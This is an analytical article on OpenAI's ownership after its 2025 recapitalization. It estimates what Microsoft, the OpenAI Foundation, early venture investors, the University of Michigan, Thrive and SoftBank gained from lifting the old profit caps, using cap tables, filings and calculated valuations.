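Very different numbers have circulated since early April 2026, when the investor Sheel Mohnot posted a table of OpenAI's shareholders on X. News sites called it a leak, but *OpenAI’s Cap Table Is Out* (2026), a post on the site of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that someone appears to have reconstructed it from public filings and data on private share sales. The table is therefore an outsider's estimate, even though it gives some holdings to two decimal places.

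| Holder | April 2026 table | Expected after the March round (calculated) | Confirmation by the companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 26.79 percent | about 23 percent | about 27 percent, but for October 2025 |
| Foundation | 25.8 percent | about 22 percent | about 26 percent, but for October 2025 |
| Employees | about 19 to 20 percent | about 21 to 22 percent | none |
| SoftBank | 11.66 percent | depends on its purchases | none found |

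Particle.news' *Leaked OpenAI Cap Table Shows Microsoft's 17x Gain, SoftBank's Big Position*, an automated summary, reports that Microsoft's entry matches its quarterly filings. That may be true of the stake before the March round, but the table's figure for its value is 26.79 percent of OpenAI's valuation after the round. To keep that percentage, Microsoft would have had to invest about $31 billion in the round (calculated), but the table lists its total investment in OpenAI as roughly $13 billion.

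The Foundation's entry has the same problem. The table lists the cost of its stake as zero, so the Foundation cannot have bought new shares, yet its percentage hardly fell. Its tax filing doesn't resolve this, because the filing gives the stake's dollar value on 31 December 2025, before the round.

The compiler included some purchases from March. Nvidia took part in that month's round, and the table lists it with a stake that cost $30.1 billion and is worth $29.6 billion, which fits a purchase at about the latest price. The table therefore seems to add the new investors' shares without reducing the stakes of Microsoft and the Foundation. The employees' listed stake fell by more than dilution explains, perhaps because the compiler assigned them whatever was left.

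If some investors had not yet paid by April and OpenAI had not yet issued their shares, the table's percentages could be right, but it should not have used the full $852 billion valuation, which includes those investors' money. The widely repeated $228 billion for Microsoft's stake is therefore about $31 billion too high, unless Microsoft bought far more in March than the table shows. The percentages for Microsoft and the Foundation are best read as slightly adjusted figures from October 2025, and those for SoftBank and the employees as estimates.

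### The confidential share-offering filing

OpenAI will probably publish its own figures when it prepares to sell shares on the stock market. On 8 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document American companies must file before such a sale. It explained why it had announced a confidential filing by saying, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). According to PitchBook (2026), the lead banks are Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the two that had disagreed so widely about OpenAI's value.

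An S-1 must name every holder of more than 5 percent of a company's voting shares and state how much its directors and top executives own. It must also give the total number of shares and describe any outstanding warrants. OpenAI's S-1 should therefore settle what percentage Microsoft, the Foundation and SoftBank each own, and it might disclose how many shares the Foundation's warrant covers. It probably wouldn't give figures for ordinary employees or for venture firms that own less than 5 percent.

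OpenAI does not appear to have made the filing public by early December 2026. American rules let a company keep its draft confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In November, Deutscher took the revenue growth of OpenAI's rival Anthropic from Anthropic's filing, but had to rely on a Financial Times report for OpenAI's.

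## What Microsoft gained

At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, Microsoft's 27 percent stake was worth about $135 billion. Under the old contracts, Microsoft could have collected at most $92 billion, before yearly increases in its cap. At the latest valuation, the stake is worth about $286 billion (calculated), and more than half of that is above the old cap, even with the increases so far.

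In exchange for its new shares, Microsoft gave up a claim to nearly half of OpenAI's profits. That claim would have paid more than the shares if OpenAI had done only moderately well. The two companies also struck several commercial deals alongside the exchange, which have to be counted separately from the gain on the shares.

### The stake compared with the old cap

| Date and valuation | Microsoft's shares | Old cap by then | Cap-lifting gain |
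|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, $500 billion | $135 billion | $104 to $110 billion | $25 to $31 billion |
| March 2026, $852 billion | $197 billion | $118 to $132 billion | $65 to $79 billion |
| November 2026, $1.25 trillion | $286 billion | $118 to $132 billion | $154 to $168 billion |

The caps, the gains and the last two share values are calculated, and all figures are before tax. The cap had risen once by October 2025 and would have risen again in January 2026. The lower figures apply if only the cap on the 2023 investment grew by 20 percent a year, and the higher figures apply if all three caps did. With no increases, the gains would be $43 billion, $105 billion and $194 billion. Each gain would be $13 billion smaller if Microsoft could have recovered its investment on top of the cap.

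The March value is 27 percent of $730 billion, the value of the existing shares. The widely repeated $228 billion is too high because it includes part of the new investors' cash. Some press reports gave a figure that was too low. In May 2026, Outlook Business cited the $852 billion valuation but put the stake at about $135 billion, a figure from October.

Microsoft held approximately 25 percent of OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the company's annual report to the American securities regulator. That is more than the 23 percent it should have had left after the March round. Buying new shares can't explain the difference. Microsoft would have needed to invest about $16 billion in the round (calculated), but its funding commitments to OpenAI since 2019 came to only $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion.

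A more likely explanation is that OpenAI had not yet issued all the new shares. Microsoft's stake would fall from 27 to 25 percent if about half of the $122 billion had arrived (a rough calculation, because both percentages are rounded). om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI*, a commentary on the previous quarterly report, gives the stake as still about 27 percent at the end of March, which fits this explanation. The shareholder table that circulated in April may therefore have had the right percentage for Microsoft at that date. The $197 billion estimate holds either way, because it depends only on how many OpenAI shares Microsoft holds and their price.

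### The value at which the shares overtake the cap

Dividing the cap by 27 percent gives the value of OpenAI at which Microsoft's shares are worth exactly as much as its old maximum.

| Yearly increases so far | Cap if all three caps rise | OpenAI's value at the crossover | Crossover if only the 2023 cap rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $92 billion | $341 billion | $341 billion |
| One (2025) | $110 billion | $409 billion | $385 billion |
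| Four (2028) | $191 billion | $707 billion | $579 billion |
| Eleven (2035) | $684 billion | $2.5 trillion | $1.8 trillion |

All these figures are calculated on the assumption that Microsoft keeps its full 27 percent. At 22.9 percent, its estimated share in November 2026, each crossover is about 18 percent higher.

OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in October 2025 was above the 2025 crossover but well below the 2028 crossover. Its current valuation of $1.25 trillion is above the 2028 crossover, even after dilution. How much the cap would have cost Microsoft therefore depends on both how much OpenAI earns and when it starts paying out profits.

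The exchange left Microsoft worse off at totals below the crossover. The next table applies the old payout order to several possible totals, assuming a $92 billion cap and no dilution.

| OpenAI pays out in total | Old units pay Microsoft | A 27 percent stake pays | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $29 billion | $14 billion | $15 billion less |
| $100 billion | $53 billion | $27 billion | $26 billion less |
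| $200 billion | $92 billion | $54 billion | $38 billion less |
| $341 billion | $92 billion | $92 billion | none |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | $135 billion | $43 billion more |
| $1 trillion | $92 billion | $270 billion | $178 billion more |

Microsoft accepted less money if OpenAI became a moderate success in exchange for uncapped returns if it became a very large one, while the charity made roughly the opposite trade.

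Microsoft may have kept some protection against a poor result. In its annual report, it gives its stake in OpenAI on an "as-converted basis" and says that its liquidation rights differ from its percentage of ownership. This suggests that it holds preferred shares, which can convert into ordinary shares but let their owner recover money before ordinary shareholders if OpenAI closes. Microsoft doesn't publish the terms. If it does have the right to recover money first, the table overstates its loss in the worst cases.

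### Why a share price is hard to compare with a cap

Subtracting the cap from the value of the shares can understate or overstate Microsoft's gain. The cap limited cash paid over many years, while a share price is today's estimate of all future payouts, discounted for delay and risk.

If OpenAI makes a single payout in 2035, and investors expect their shares to grow by 10 percent a year until then, Microsoft's shares, worth $135 billion in October 2025, would have to pay about $350 billion. If the cap had stayed at $92 billion, Microsoft would have lost $258 billion of that. Discounted at 10 percent a year, that loss is worth about $100 billion in October 2025, more than twice the $43 billion found by subtracting the cap from the shares' value at that date.

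The cap's yearly increase reverses this result. By 2035 the cap would be between $478 billion and $684 billion, too high to limit a payment of $350 billion. Microsoft's old units also entitled it to a larger share of profits than its new shares do. If OpenAI grew from $500 billion to about $1.3 trillion by then and paid out everything, the old units would have brought Microsoft between $478 billion and $640 billion (calculated). On these assumptions, the exchange was a bad deal for Microsoft at the October 2025 price.

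Since then, OpenAI's growth has made the deal look much better. With its diluted stake, Microsoft comes out ahead in 2035 if OpenAI is then worth at least $2.1 trillion to $3 trillion, depending on which caps would have risen. Reaching that range would take growth of 6 to 10 percent a year from today's valuation. The threshold is lower if payouts start sooner.

Uncertainty about the stake's final value also makes removing the cap worth more than the $25 billion difference between a price of $135 billion and a cap of $110 billion. For example, that price could reflect an even chance of the stake ending up worth nothing or $270 billion. The cap would leave the bad outcome unchanged and cut the good one by $160 billion, so it would cost Microsoft $80 billion on average.

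The figures in the first table are therefore best read as the amount Microsoft would have above its cap if it could sell all its shares at the stated price on the stated date, not as its gain from the exchange. At the October 2025 price, it's unclear whether Microsoft gained from the exchange. At the current price it probably did, unless payouts are about a decade away and all three of its caps would have kept rising.

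### The gains in Microsoft's accounts

Almost none of this wealth appears in Microsoft's reported profits. Microsoft has influence over OpenAI without controlling it, so it uses the equity method of accounting. Under this method, Microsoft records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses and ignores the market price of its stake.

Microsoft's liquidation rights differ from its percentage of ownership, so it calculates its share by working out how much it would receive if OpenAI distributed all its net assets at book value, then recording the change in that amount. Book value is roughly what a company's assets cost, less wear and debts. It includes OpenAI's cash and equipment but leaves out the future profits that investors are paying for.

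| Period | Effect of OpenAI on Microsoft's net income (profit after tax) |
|---|---|
| Year to June 2024 | $1.1 billion loss |
| Year to June 2025 | $3.6 billion loss |
| Quarter to September 2025 | $3.1 billion loss |
| Quarter to December 2025 | $7.6 billion gain |
| Quarter to March 2026 | close to zero |
| Quarter to June 2026 | $480 million gain |
| Quarter to September 2026 | $207 million gain |

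All the figures come from Microsoft. The first two are in its annual report. Microsoft announced the $7.6 billion gain with its results for the December quarter. Its *FY27 Q1* results list the latest gain and the loss from a year earlier. For the March quarter, Microsoft (2026) reported a loss of $19 million before tax.

The big gain came mainly from dilution, which reduces an investor's percentage but can increase the book value of her stake. Suppose an investor owns 30 percent of a company with a book value of $10 billion, a stake worth $3 billion. New investors then pay the company $40 billion for a tenth of its shares. Her stake falls to 27 percent, but the company's book value rises to $50 billion, so her stake is now worth $13.5 billion. She records a gain of $10.5 billion, although she has sold nothing and received no cash.

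Microsoft recorded a similar gain when OpenAI's recapitalization reduced its percentage stake. The gain appeared in the quarter when the caps ended, but it doesn't measure what removing them was worth.

The om.co commentary wrongly describes such gains as markups to OpenAI's latest valuation. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion in March 2026, yet Microsoft recorded almost nothing that quarter and only $480 million in the next. Microsoft may record such investments up to three months late, but a markup would still have added tens of billions of dollars over the two quarters.

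The $480 million was a gain for Microsoft. In its June results, Microsoft (2026) put the figure in brackets, which normally indicate a loss, because the column lists adjustments that remove OpenAI's effect from Microsoft's profit, and removing a gain means subtracting it. Microsoft confirms in the notes that OpenAI increased its net income that quarter, and by $4.96 billion over the full year.

Across all the periods in the table, Microsoft's total gain was only about $0.4 billion (calculated), because the earlier losses cancel nearly all of the later gains. At the end of June 2026, Microsoft valued all its equity-method investments together at $12.0 billion, so the book value of its OpenAI stake was no more than about 6 percent of the stake's $197 billion market value. Most of the difference would reach Microsoft's reported profits only when it sold shares.

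Microsoft's much smaller stake in OpenAI's rival Anthropic produced a larger gain in the June quarter, $3.2 billion, presumably because Microsoft accounts for it differently. When Microsoft has too little influence over a private company to use the equity method, it can adjust the value of its investment whenever someone buys similar shares at a new price.

### Computing, technology and revenue share

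Microsoft earns far more from selling services to OpenAI than its accounts show from its investment in the company. Its revenue from OpenAI, including a share of OpenAI's own revenue, was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that it reached $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue. That was more than Microsoft took in from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows and Surface computers. At that rate, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI would add up to its original $92 billion profit cap in a little over two years.

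Much of this revenue comes from Azure, and CIO Dive reports that OpenAI promised in October 2025 to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it bid for OpenAI's new computing contracts before anyone else. That right was probably worth less than it sounds, because Microsoft couldn't have taken on every new contract. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said the same week that Azure was already short of capacity.

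The $250 billion is revenue, and Microsoft has to build and run data centres to earn it. The part of Microsoft that includes Azure kept 41 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the year to June 2026. At that margin, the contract would produce a profit of about $103 billion before tax (calculated). The true figure is likely to be lower, because AI computing costs more to provide than Microsoft's older products and because OpenAI pays preferential prices, according to widespread reports mentioned by om.co.

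Microsoft's gains also depend on OpenAI being able to pay it. By spring 2026, OpenAI had promised Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon more than $1.15 trillion for infrastructure, while its annual revenue was about $25 billion, according to a PitchBook analyst cited by om.co.

Microsoft has paid $11.9 billion into OpenAI since 2019, less than half of the revenue it took from OpenAI in one year. Most of that year's revenue must therefore have come from OpenAI's customers and other investors. The commentary's claim that the money goes in a circle, from Microsoft to OpenAI as investment and back as cloud revenue, reasonably described the early years but can't explain the current revenue.

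The two companies changed their agreement again in April 2026. Microsoft kept its licence to use OpenAI's technology in its products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can now sell its products through other cloud providers, though it must normally launch them on Azure first. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. The licence is probably very valuable, since Microsoft's Copilot assistants have relied on OpenAI's models, but nobody has published a price for it.

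OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, but the total now has a limit. Outlook Business puts the limit at $38 billion, citing a report by The Information that relied on a person familiar with the arrangement. The rate is 20 percent, so OpenAI would reach the limit after $190 billion of revenue. It's unclear whether payments from before April count towards the limit.

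Microsoft may have given up at least $45 billion (calculated) by agreeing to a $38 billion limit on its revenue share. While the companies were still negotiating the exchange, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to save more than $50 billion by reducing the share of revenue it paid to Microsoft and other partners from just under 20 percent to about 8 percent by the end of the decade. For a cut of at most 12 percentage points to save that much, OpenAI's revenue over the period would have to be at least $417 billion. A 20 percent share of that would be $83 billion, which is $45 billion more than the limit. This estimate depends on OpenAI's forecast, and OpenAI missed several monthly revenue targets in early 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by om.co.

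Within six months of the profit cap ending, Microsoft accepted a cap on the revenue OpenAI shares with it. OpenAI makes these payments whether or not it earns a profit. The old cap never covered them, Azure sales or the licence.

| Item | Amount | Did it come from lifting the profit cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares above the old cap | $154 to $168 billion in November 2026 | yes |
| Value of the shares up to the old cap | $118 to $132 billion | no, the old rules allowed it |
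| Azure commitment | $250 billion of revenue | no, a separate trade |
| Technology licence through 2032 | unknown | no, a separate trade |
| Revenue share | reportedly up to $38 billion | no, an older right that Microsoft agreed to limit |
| First refusal and exclusivity | unknown | no, Microsoft gave these up |

The cap and the October 2025 trades are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because the companies negotiated them together. The April 2026 concessions are easier to separate because they came after the exchange had closed.

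### Nadella's defence of the return

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified about the $92 billion projection in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. He confirmed the figures but said the investment carried real risk and the return could just as easily have been zero, GeekWire reports. He told the jury it had "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg Law.

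If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft would have lost years as well as its investment. Nadella called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI. Microsoft diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and came to depend on another company for its most important technology.

The risk Microsoft took is a good argument for a high return, but the old cap already allowed one. Microsoft could receive up to $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times what it put in. At that multiple, it would break even on average if it had a 14 percent chance of reaching the cap and otherwise got nothing (calculated, ignoring the years before payment). For the first $1 billion, which had a cap of 20 times, a 5 percent chance was enough. Microsoft agreed to these terms when the risk of losing everything was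 greatest. By October 2025, OpenAI was worth $500 billion and that risk was much smaller.

The risk Nadella described therefore justifies the first $92 billion better than it justifies anything above that amount. A better argument for the rest is that, in the exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to early repayment and to 49 percent of profits up to the cap.

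## What venture investors and SoftBank gained

The value of Microsoft's shares passed its old cap soon after the exchange, if not before. The venture investors of 2019 had caps of 100 times their money and are probably still below them, even at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors who came in during 2024 and 2025 made much of their money conditional on the end of the old payout order, so the price they paid probably already reflected it. Amazon, Nvidia and others who have bought in since the exchange got uncapped shares. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank has bought in repeatedly since 2024 and reports a gain of $45 billion, but any publicly known OpenAI cap would have allowed that gain.

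### The first investors and the 100-times cap

Khosla Ventures, the firm of Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla, was OpenAI's first venture capital backer. It invested $50 million in 2019, which Khosla later said was twice as much as any other initial investment he had made in 40 years, according to Fortune (2023). He also sent his fund's investors the only apology letter in the firm's history, admitting how "foolhardy" the deal looked, Fortune (2026) reported.

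Under a cap of 100 times, a $50 million investment could return at most $5 billion. An investor with a 1 percent chance of reaching the cap would break even on average, even if she lost everything otherwise. This calculation ignores how long she would wait for the money. The old rules therefore already offered Khosla a generous reward for a risk that looked foolhardy.

Khosla's stake is reportedly worth about $1.5 billion, or 30 times the investment. This is an outside estimate with no clear date or price basis, but there is a rough way to check it. The two unofficial lists of OpenAI's shareholders from autumn 2025 put the first investors' combined stake at 1 percent. The Next Web, citing an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, names five of these investors and gives the amounts they put in, which total $133 million. The partners other than Microsoft appear to have contributed roughly $176 million,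 so The Next Web's list may leave out some smaller investors.

The table divides the 1 percent in proportion to the money each investor put in. The lower values assume that these investments total $176 million, and the higher ones assume $133 million.

| Investor | Paid in | Cap at 100 times | Value in October 2025 | Value in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khosla Ventures | $50 million | $5 billion | $1.4 to $1.9 billion | $3.0 to $4.0 billion |
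| Aphorism Foundation (Reid Hoffman) | $50 million | $5 billion | $1.4 to $1.9 billion | $3.0 to $4.0 billion |
| University of Michigan | $20 million | $2 billion | $0.6 to $0.8 billion | $1.2 to $1.6 billion |
| A Y Combinator fund | $10 million | $1 billion | $0.3 to $0.4 billion | $0.6 to $0.8 billion |
| Trust of Paul Buchheit | $3 million | $0.3 billion | about $0.1 billion | about $0.2 billion |

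The calculated caps and values assume that all five investors had the 100-times cap and kept their whole stakes. The $1.5 billion reported for Khosla's stake fits the October 2025 price. At the latest price, the stake would be worth 60 to 80 times the investment, still below the cap, so Khosla would gain nothing from the cap's removal. The stake would reach its $5 billion cap once OpenAI was worth about $1.6 trillion to $2.1 trillion, or more after further dilution.

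The main weakness of this estimate is the 1 percent figure, which is rounded and comes from two unreliable posts. If the true figure were close to 1.5 percent, Khosla's stake would now be worth 90 to 120 times its investment and might just have passed the cap. But the 20 percent yearly increase may also have applied to the first investors' caps. Those caps would then have risen to 144 times the investment by 2026, or $7.2 billion for Khosla, and Khosla would be below its cap on any of these estimates.

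Removing the cap benefits Khosla even before its stake reaches $5 billion. If the stake is worth $4 billion today because it has an even chance of ending up at $8 billion or nothing, the old cap would cut the good outcome to $5 billion and cost Khosla $1.5 billion on average.

Khosla's share after the exchange appears to have been about 0.3 percent, although Fortune's 2026 article also reports that Khosla invested at a valuation of $1 billion. At that valuation, a $50 million investment would suggest a 5 percent stake, worth $25 billion if the company is valued at $500 billion. But Khosla's units were capped, and the charity's claim to everything above the caps had no price. When the exchange turned all these claims into shares, the charity received 26 percent, and Microsoft and the employees also held large stakes by then.

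### The University of Michigan's $2 billion

In May 2026 many news sites reported that the University of Michigan had turned $20 million into $2 billion. If $2 billion was the market value of its stake, Michigan had reached its cap exactly. Khosla invested two and a half times as much in the same round, so its stake should then have been worth $5 billion. The reports on Michigan's and Khosla's stakes can't both be right about market value unless the two investors had different terms.

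Michigan's direct investment in OpenAI is well supported, since Fortune (2023) had already found it separately in public records. Miami Herald's *University of Michigan endowment to reportedly get $2 billion richer*, which carries a Detroit newspaper's report, puts the investment before Microsoft's $1 billion investment of July 2019. Michigan must have bought units in the for-profit arm, because a nonprofit has no stakes to sell, although The Next Web describes the investment as one in a nonprofit. SoftBank's company profile of OpenAI Group dates its founding to November 2018, so Michigan probably invested between then and July 2019.

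The $2 billion is almost certainly the cap. The Next Web's headline says the stake is "now worth" that much, but its article gives the figure in the court exhibit as a "target redemption value". Redeeming a unit means paying it off and cancelling it, which is what happens under a profit cap once the holder has received the full amount. The sum is also exactly 100 times the investment, and a market value is unlikely to be such a round multiple. Microsoft's papers used similar language. Bloomberg Law describes $92 billion as the company's targeted return, and that figure was also its cap.

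The Miami Herald gives a third version, in which Michigan's stake would be worth $2 billion when OpenAI goes public. That is possible but would be a coincidence. By the table's estimates, Michigan's stake would reach $2 billion at the same OpenAI valuation that would make Khosla's worth $5 billion. The university had not commented when the article appeared.

The old rules already allowed Michigan's $20 million to become $2 billion, and holders of capped units could sell them, as employees did in the tender offers. The Next Web nonetheless credits OpenAI's restructuring with that increase and says that without it the money would have had no way out. In October 2025, the restructuring gave Michigan the right to returns above $2 billion, but Michigan probably hasn't yet gained anything from that right, even on paper.

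24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026) adds that Michigan reportedly ranked ahead of Microsoft in the payout order. Michigan may therefore be one of the unidentified "first close partners" who were first in line. The article is not strong evidence, though, because it puts Microsoft's investment at $23 billion, about $10 billion more than Microsoft reports.

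More than half of the $133 million came from a public university and Hoffman's charitable foundation. So if OpenAI becomes valuable enough that the 100-times caps would have limited investors' returns, part of the money OpenAI's charity loses because the caps were lifted will go to other institutions with public purposes, though not to ones that exist to spread the benefits of AGI.

### What the first investors gave up

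The first investors seem to have gained less from the exchange than Microsoft did. If OpenAI had paid out $500 billion at once under the old rules, it would have reached all the caps, which totaled roughly $250 billion, and the five named investors would have received $13.3 billion. Instead, the first investors together received shares worth about $5 billion, based on their 1 percent stake. By the same method, Microsoft would have been due 21 percent of the company, but it received 27 percent.

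One explanation is that nobody expected a single large payout. An investor with a cap of 100 times its investment and a tiny slice of the 49 percent that went to venture investors and employees might have waited decades to collect the full amount, so a careful buyer would have paid far less than $5 billion for Khosla's old unit. Another possible reason is that the smaller investors had no veto.

Khosla's new shares will pay more than the most its old unit could have paid only if OpenAI ends up worth around $2 trillion or more. Below that, whether Khosla gained depends on how quickly the old unit would have paid out, and Khosla might well have done better by keeping it.

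### The conditions attached to the 2024 and 2025 money

By autumn 2024, new investors were no longer willing to accept the caps as they stood. Thrive Capital, a New York venture firm, led a $6.6 billion funding round that October at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports, the investors received convertible notes, which are loans that later turn into shares. They could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its restructuring within two years. Reuters reported during the talks that if the restructuring failed, OpenAI would have to renegotiate the valuation, probably to a lower figure.

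The refund protected Thrive and the others from having to keep capped units, but it did not entitle them to any of the growth in OpenAI's value, so they still had good reason to want the exchange to succeed. The Information wrote before the exchange that the old structure would keep newer investors, including Thrive and SoftBank, from making major gains.

SoftBank's March 2025 agreement was larger, and its terms are public. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) describes a round of up to $40 billion in two payments, both at a pre-money valuation of $260 billion.

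| | If the recapitalization happened in time | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| First payment, April 2025 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Second payment, planned for December 2025 | up to $30 billion | $10 billion |
| Total | up to $40 billion | $20 billion |

SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the total on to other investors. It could withhold $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025, or early 2026 in certain circumstances. Together with the refundable $6.6 billion from 2024, this made $26.6 billion that depended on the restructuring (calculated).

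The condition was that OpenAI's for-profit arm "completes a recapitalization of its economic waterfall", meaning that it replaces its payout order. The announcement mentions no condition about who controlled OpenAI, which helps explain why OpenAI gave way on control in May 2025 but not on the caps.

SoftBank approved its final $22.5 billion around the time of the exchange and paid it on 26 December 2025, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Other investors contributed $11 billion, slightly more than planned, because demand exceeded the amount on offer. That demand isn't surprising, since the price agreed in March still applied. It valued OpenAI at $300 billion including the new money, and the company was by then worth $500 billion.

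At the October price, the shares that SoftBank bought for $22.5 billion in December were worth about $37.5 billion (calculated). SoftBank gained the $15 billion difference because it had agreed on a price early, but part of the gain also depended on the recapitalization. Without it, SoftBank's second payment would have been only $10 billion. The other $12.5 billion, invested at the old price, bought shares worth $8.3 billion more than they cost (calculated). This $8.3 billion gain came at the expense of existing shareholders, including the charity, whose stakes were diluted.

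SoftBank also got the kind of protection that Microsoft seems to have. Its rights were to convert into preferred shares with a "1x liquidation preference", which lets it recover the amount it invested before common stockholders receive anything. The preferred shares become common stock when OpenAI lists on a stock exchange.

Until then, a short payout order still exists for bad outcomes. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst's note from the data company PitchBook, puts the total OpenAI has raised at $185.9 billion. If all that money carried the same protection, which isn't known, common shareholders would receive nothing from a sale for less than that amount. The Foundation probably holds common stock, since it paid no cash for its stake. If so, its 26 percent stake would be worth 26 percent of the company only if OpenAI did reasonably well.

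### Whether the price already assumed the end of the caps

An investor gains from the removal of a cap only if she paid the price of a capped unit. Suppose a unit is worth $80 with a cap and $100 without one, and a new investor has $1,000 to spend. If she pays $80 per unit, she gets 12.5 units, which are worth $1,250 once the cap is lifted. If she pays $100, she gets 10 units worth $1,000 and gains nothing.

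In the second case, the people who already held units benefit. The company raises the same $1,000 but issues a fifth fewer units, so the earlier holders keep a larger share of the company. Anyone who sells units to the new investor at $100 gets the benefit in cash, as employees who sold to SoftBank in autumn 2025 did.

Normally a buyer would pay something between the capped and uncapped prices, since the cap might stay. But if the investor can get her money back in that case, she can safely pay the full $100, because she will keep the unit only if it is uncapped. The October 2024 terms came close to this. If Reuters was right that failure to lift the caps would reopen the valuation, the $157 billion was openly a price for a company without caps.

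SoftBank's terms give weaker support. The announcement lists the same $260 billion valuation with or without the recapitalization. Without it, SoftBank would still have had to leave the first $10 billion in and pay another $10 billion, so half of the round had no protection. A careful buyer would have wanted a discount for the risk of being left with capped units, so SoftBank probably paid somewhat less than the full uncapped price and gained something when the exchange went through.

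Even a modest discount would have been worth a lot. At a pre-money valuation of $260 billion, $40 billion bought 13.3 percent of OpenAI. At a valuation one fifth lower, it would have bought 16.1 percent. The difference was worth about $14 billion at the October 2025 price (calculated). If the investors of March 2025 could have demanded such a discount and didn't, earlier holders kept that amount.

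Jiji Press' *SoftBank Group Posts Record 2.9-T.-Yen Profit* (2025) reports that SoftBank booked a gain of 2,157 billion yen on OpenAI between April and September 2025, or about $14 billion at the exchange rate in SoftBank's March announcement. The period ended four weeks before the exchange, when the old contracts were still in force. At a $500 billion valuation, the units SoftBank had paid for could not have gained that much in six months, so the figure almost certainly includes a gain on its right to buy more at the March price. SoftBank was therefore already assuming a price well above $300 billion before OpenAI formally removed any caps.

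The valuation also stayed at $500 billion when the exchange closed. If buyers had been pricing OpenAI as a capped company, its units should have jumped in value that day. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI's shares don't trade daily and the next price came months later. Still, Altman had announced in May that the caps would be removed, and sophisticated buyers are unlikely to have ignored that.

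On balance, the entry-price argument holds for most of this money. Investors who bought in 2024 paid a price that assumed the change, and those who bought in 2025 paid most of it. Much of the benefit their units appeared to receive in October 2025 had therefore already gone to Microsoft, the employees and the first investors, because the high price meant that the two funding rounds diluted their stakes less. The charity also benefited from the high price, since the same rounds seem to have diluted its stake.

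The newer investors still did very well despite this. The next table shows the value of each dollar invested, excluding any shares issued outside the funding rounds.

| Funding round | In October 2025 | In March 2026 | In November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (Thrive and others) | $2.80 | $4.00 | $5.90 |
| March 2025 (SoftBank and others) | $1.70 | $2.40 | $3.50 |
| March 2026 (Amazon, Nvidia and others) | not yet invested | $1.00 | $1.50 |

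These figures are calculated and rounded. Thrive reportedly put in more than $1 billion, which would now be worth about $6 billion or more.

Nobody has published the caps that would have applied to these investors if the exchange had failed. The lowest publicly known OpenAI cap is six times the amount invested, which applied to Microsoft's 2021 and 2023 investments. Under that cap, the October 2024 investors would be close to the limit and SoftBank would still be far from it. Thrive may therefore soon gain from the lifting of the caps in the strict sense, though it already paid for at least part of that gain in its entry price.

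### SoftBank's reported gains

SoftBank reports its OpenAI stake at fair value, an estimate of what the shares would sell for, and counts every change in that estimate as a profit or loss. Microsoft uses the equity method instead, which is the main reason it has booked almost no overall gain on a stake about twice as large.

| Date | Paid in so far | Value | Gain | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
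| 31 March 2026 | $34.6 billion | $79.6 billion | $45.0 billion | SoftBank's accounts |
| 30 September 2026 | $54.6 billion | $99.6 billion | $45.0 billion | SoftBank's accounts |
| 1 October 2026 | $64.6 billion | $109.6 billion | $45.0 billion | calculated at the March 2026 price |
| November 2026 | $64.6 billion | about $159 billion | about $95 billion | calculated at the $1.25 trillion valuation |

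The March value comes from Quartz (2026), which reports that $42.1 billion of the gain arose in the year to March. EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026) gives the September figures from SoftBank's six-month report. 观点新媒体's *软银第二财季亏损1.12万亿日元 对OpenAI累计投资646亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news report, gives the same figures.

SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at the price set in the March 2026 funding round. It held about 11 percent at the end of 2025, and the $79.6 billion value of its stake is 10.9 percent of the round's $730 billion pre-money valuation. Over the next six months, SoftBank invested another $20 billion and the value of its stake rose by exactly $20 billion, so it had kept the March price and had not yet recorded a gain on its new shares. The $1.25 trillion valuation came after the September accounts, and SoftBank's next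 quarterly report should show whether it accepts that price.

The shareholder table of April 2026, an outsider's estimate, understates SoftBank's gain by about $10 billion. It lists $64.6 billion paid in, which includes all three $10 billion payments due in 2026, and a stake worth $99.3 billion. With all three payments included, the stake was worth $109.6 billion at the March price. That is 12.9 percent of $852 billion, which matches the ownership of approximately 13 percent in SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). The $99.6 billion in SoftBank's September accounts is close to the table's value only by coincidence, because it leaves out the last payment.

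Strictly speaking, probably none of the $45 billion came from lifting the caps. At the March price, SoftBank's investment was worth 2.3 times what it had paid, far below any known cap, and even at the latest price the March 2025 investment has grown only 3.5 times. The gain came from OpenAI's rising value and from SoftBank's right to keep buying at an old price. The exchange mattered mainly because it let SoftBank use that right in full.

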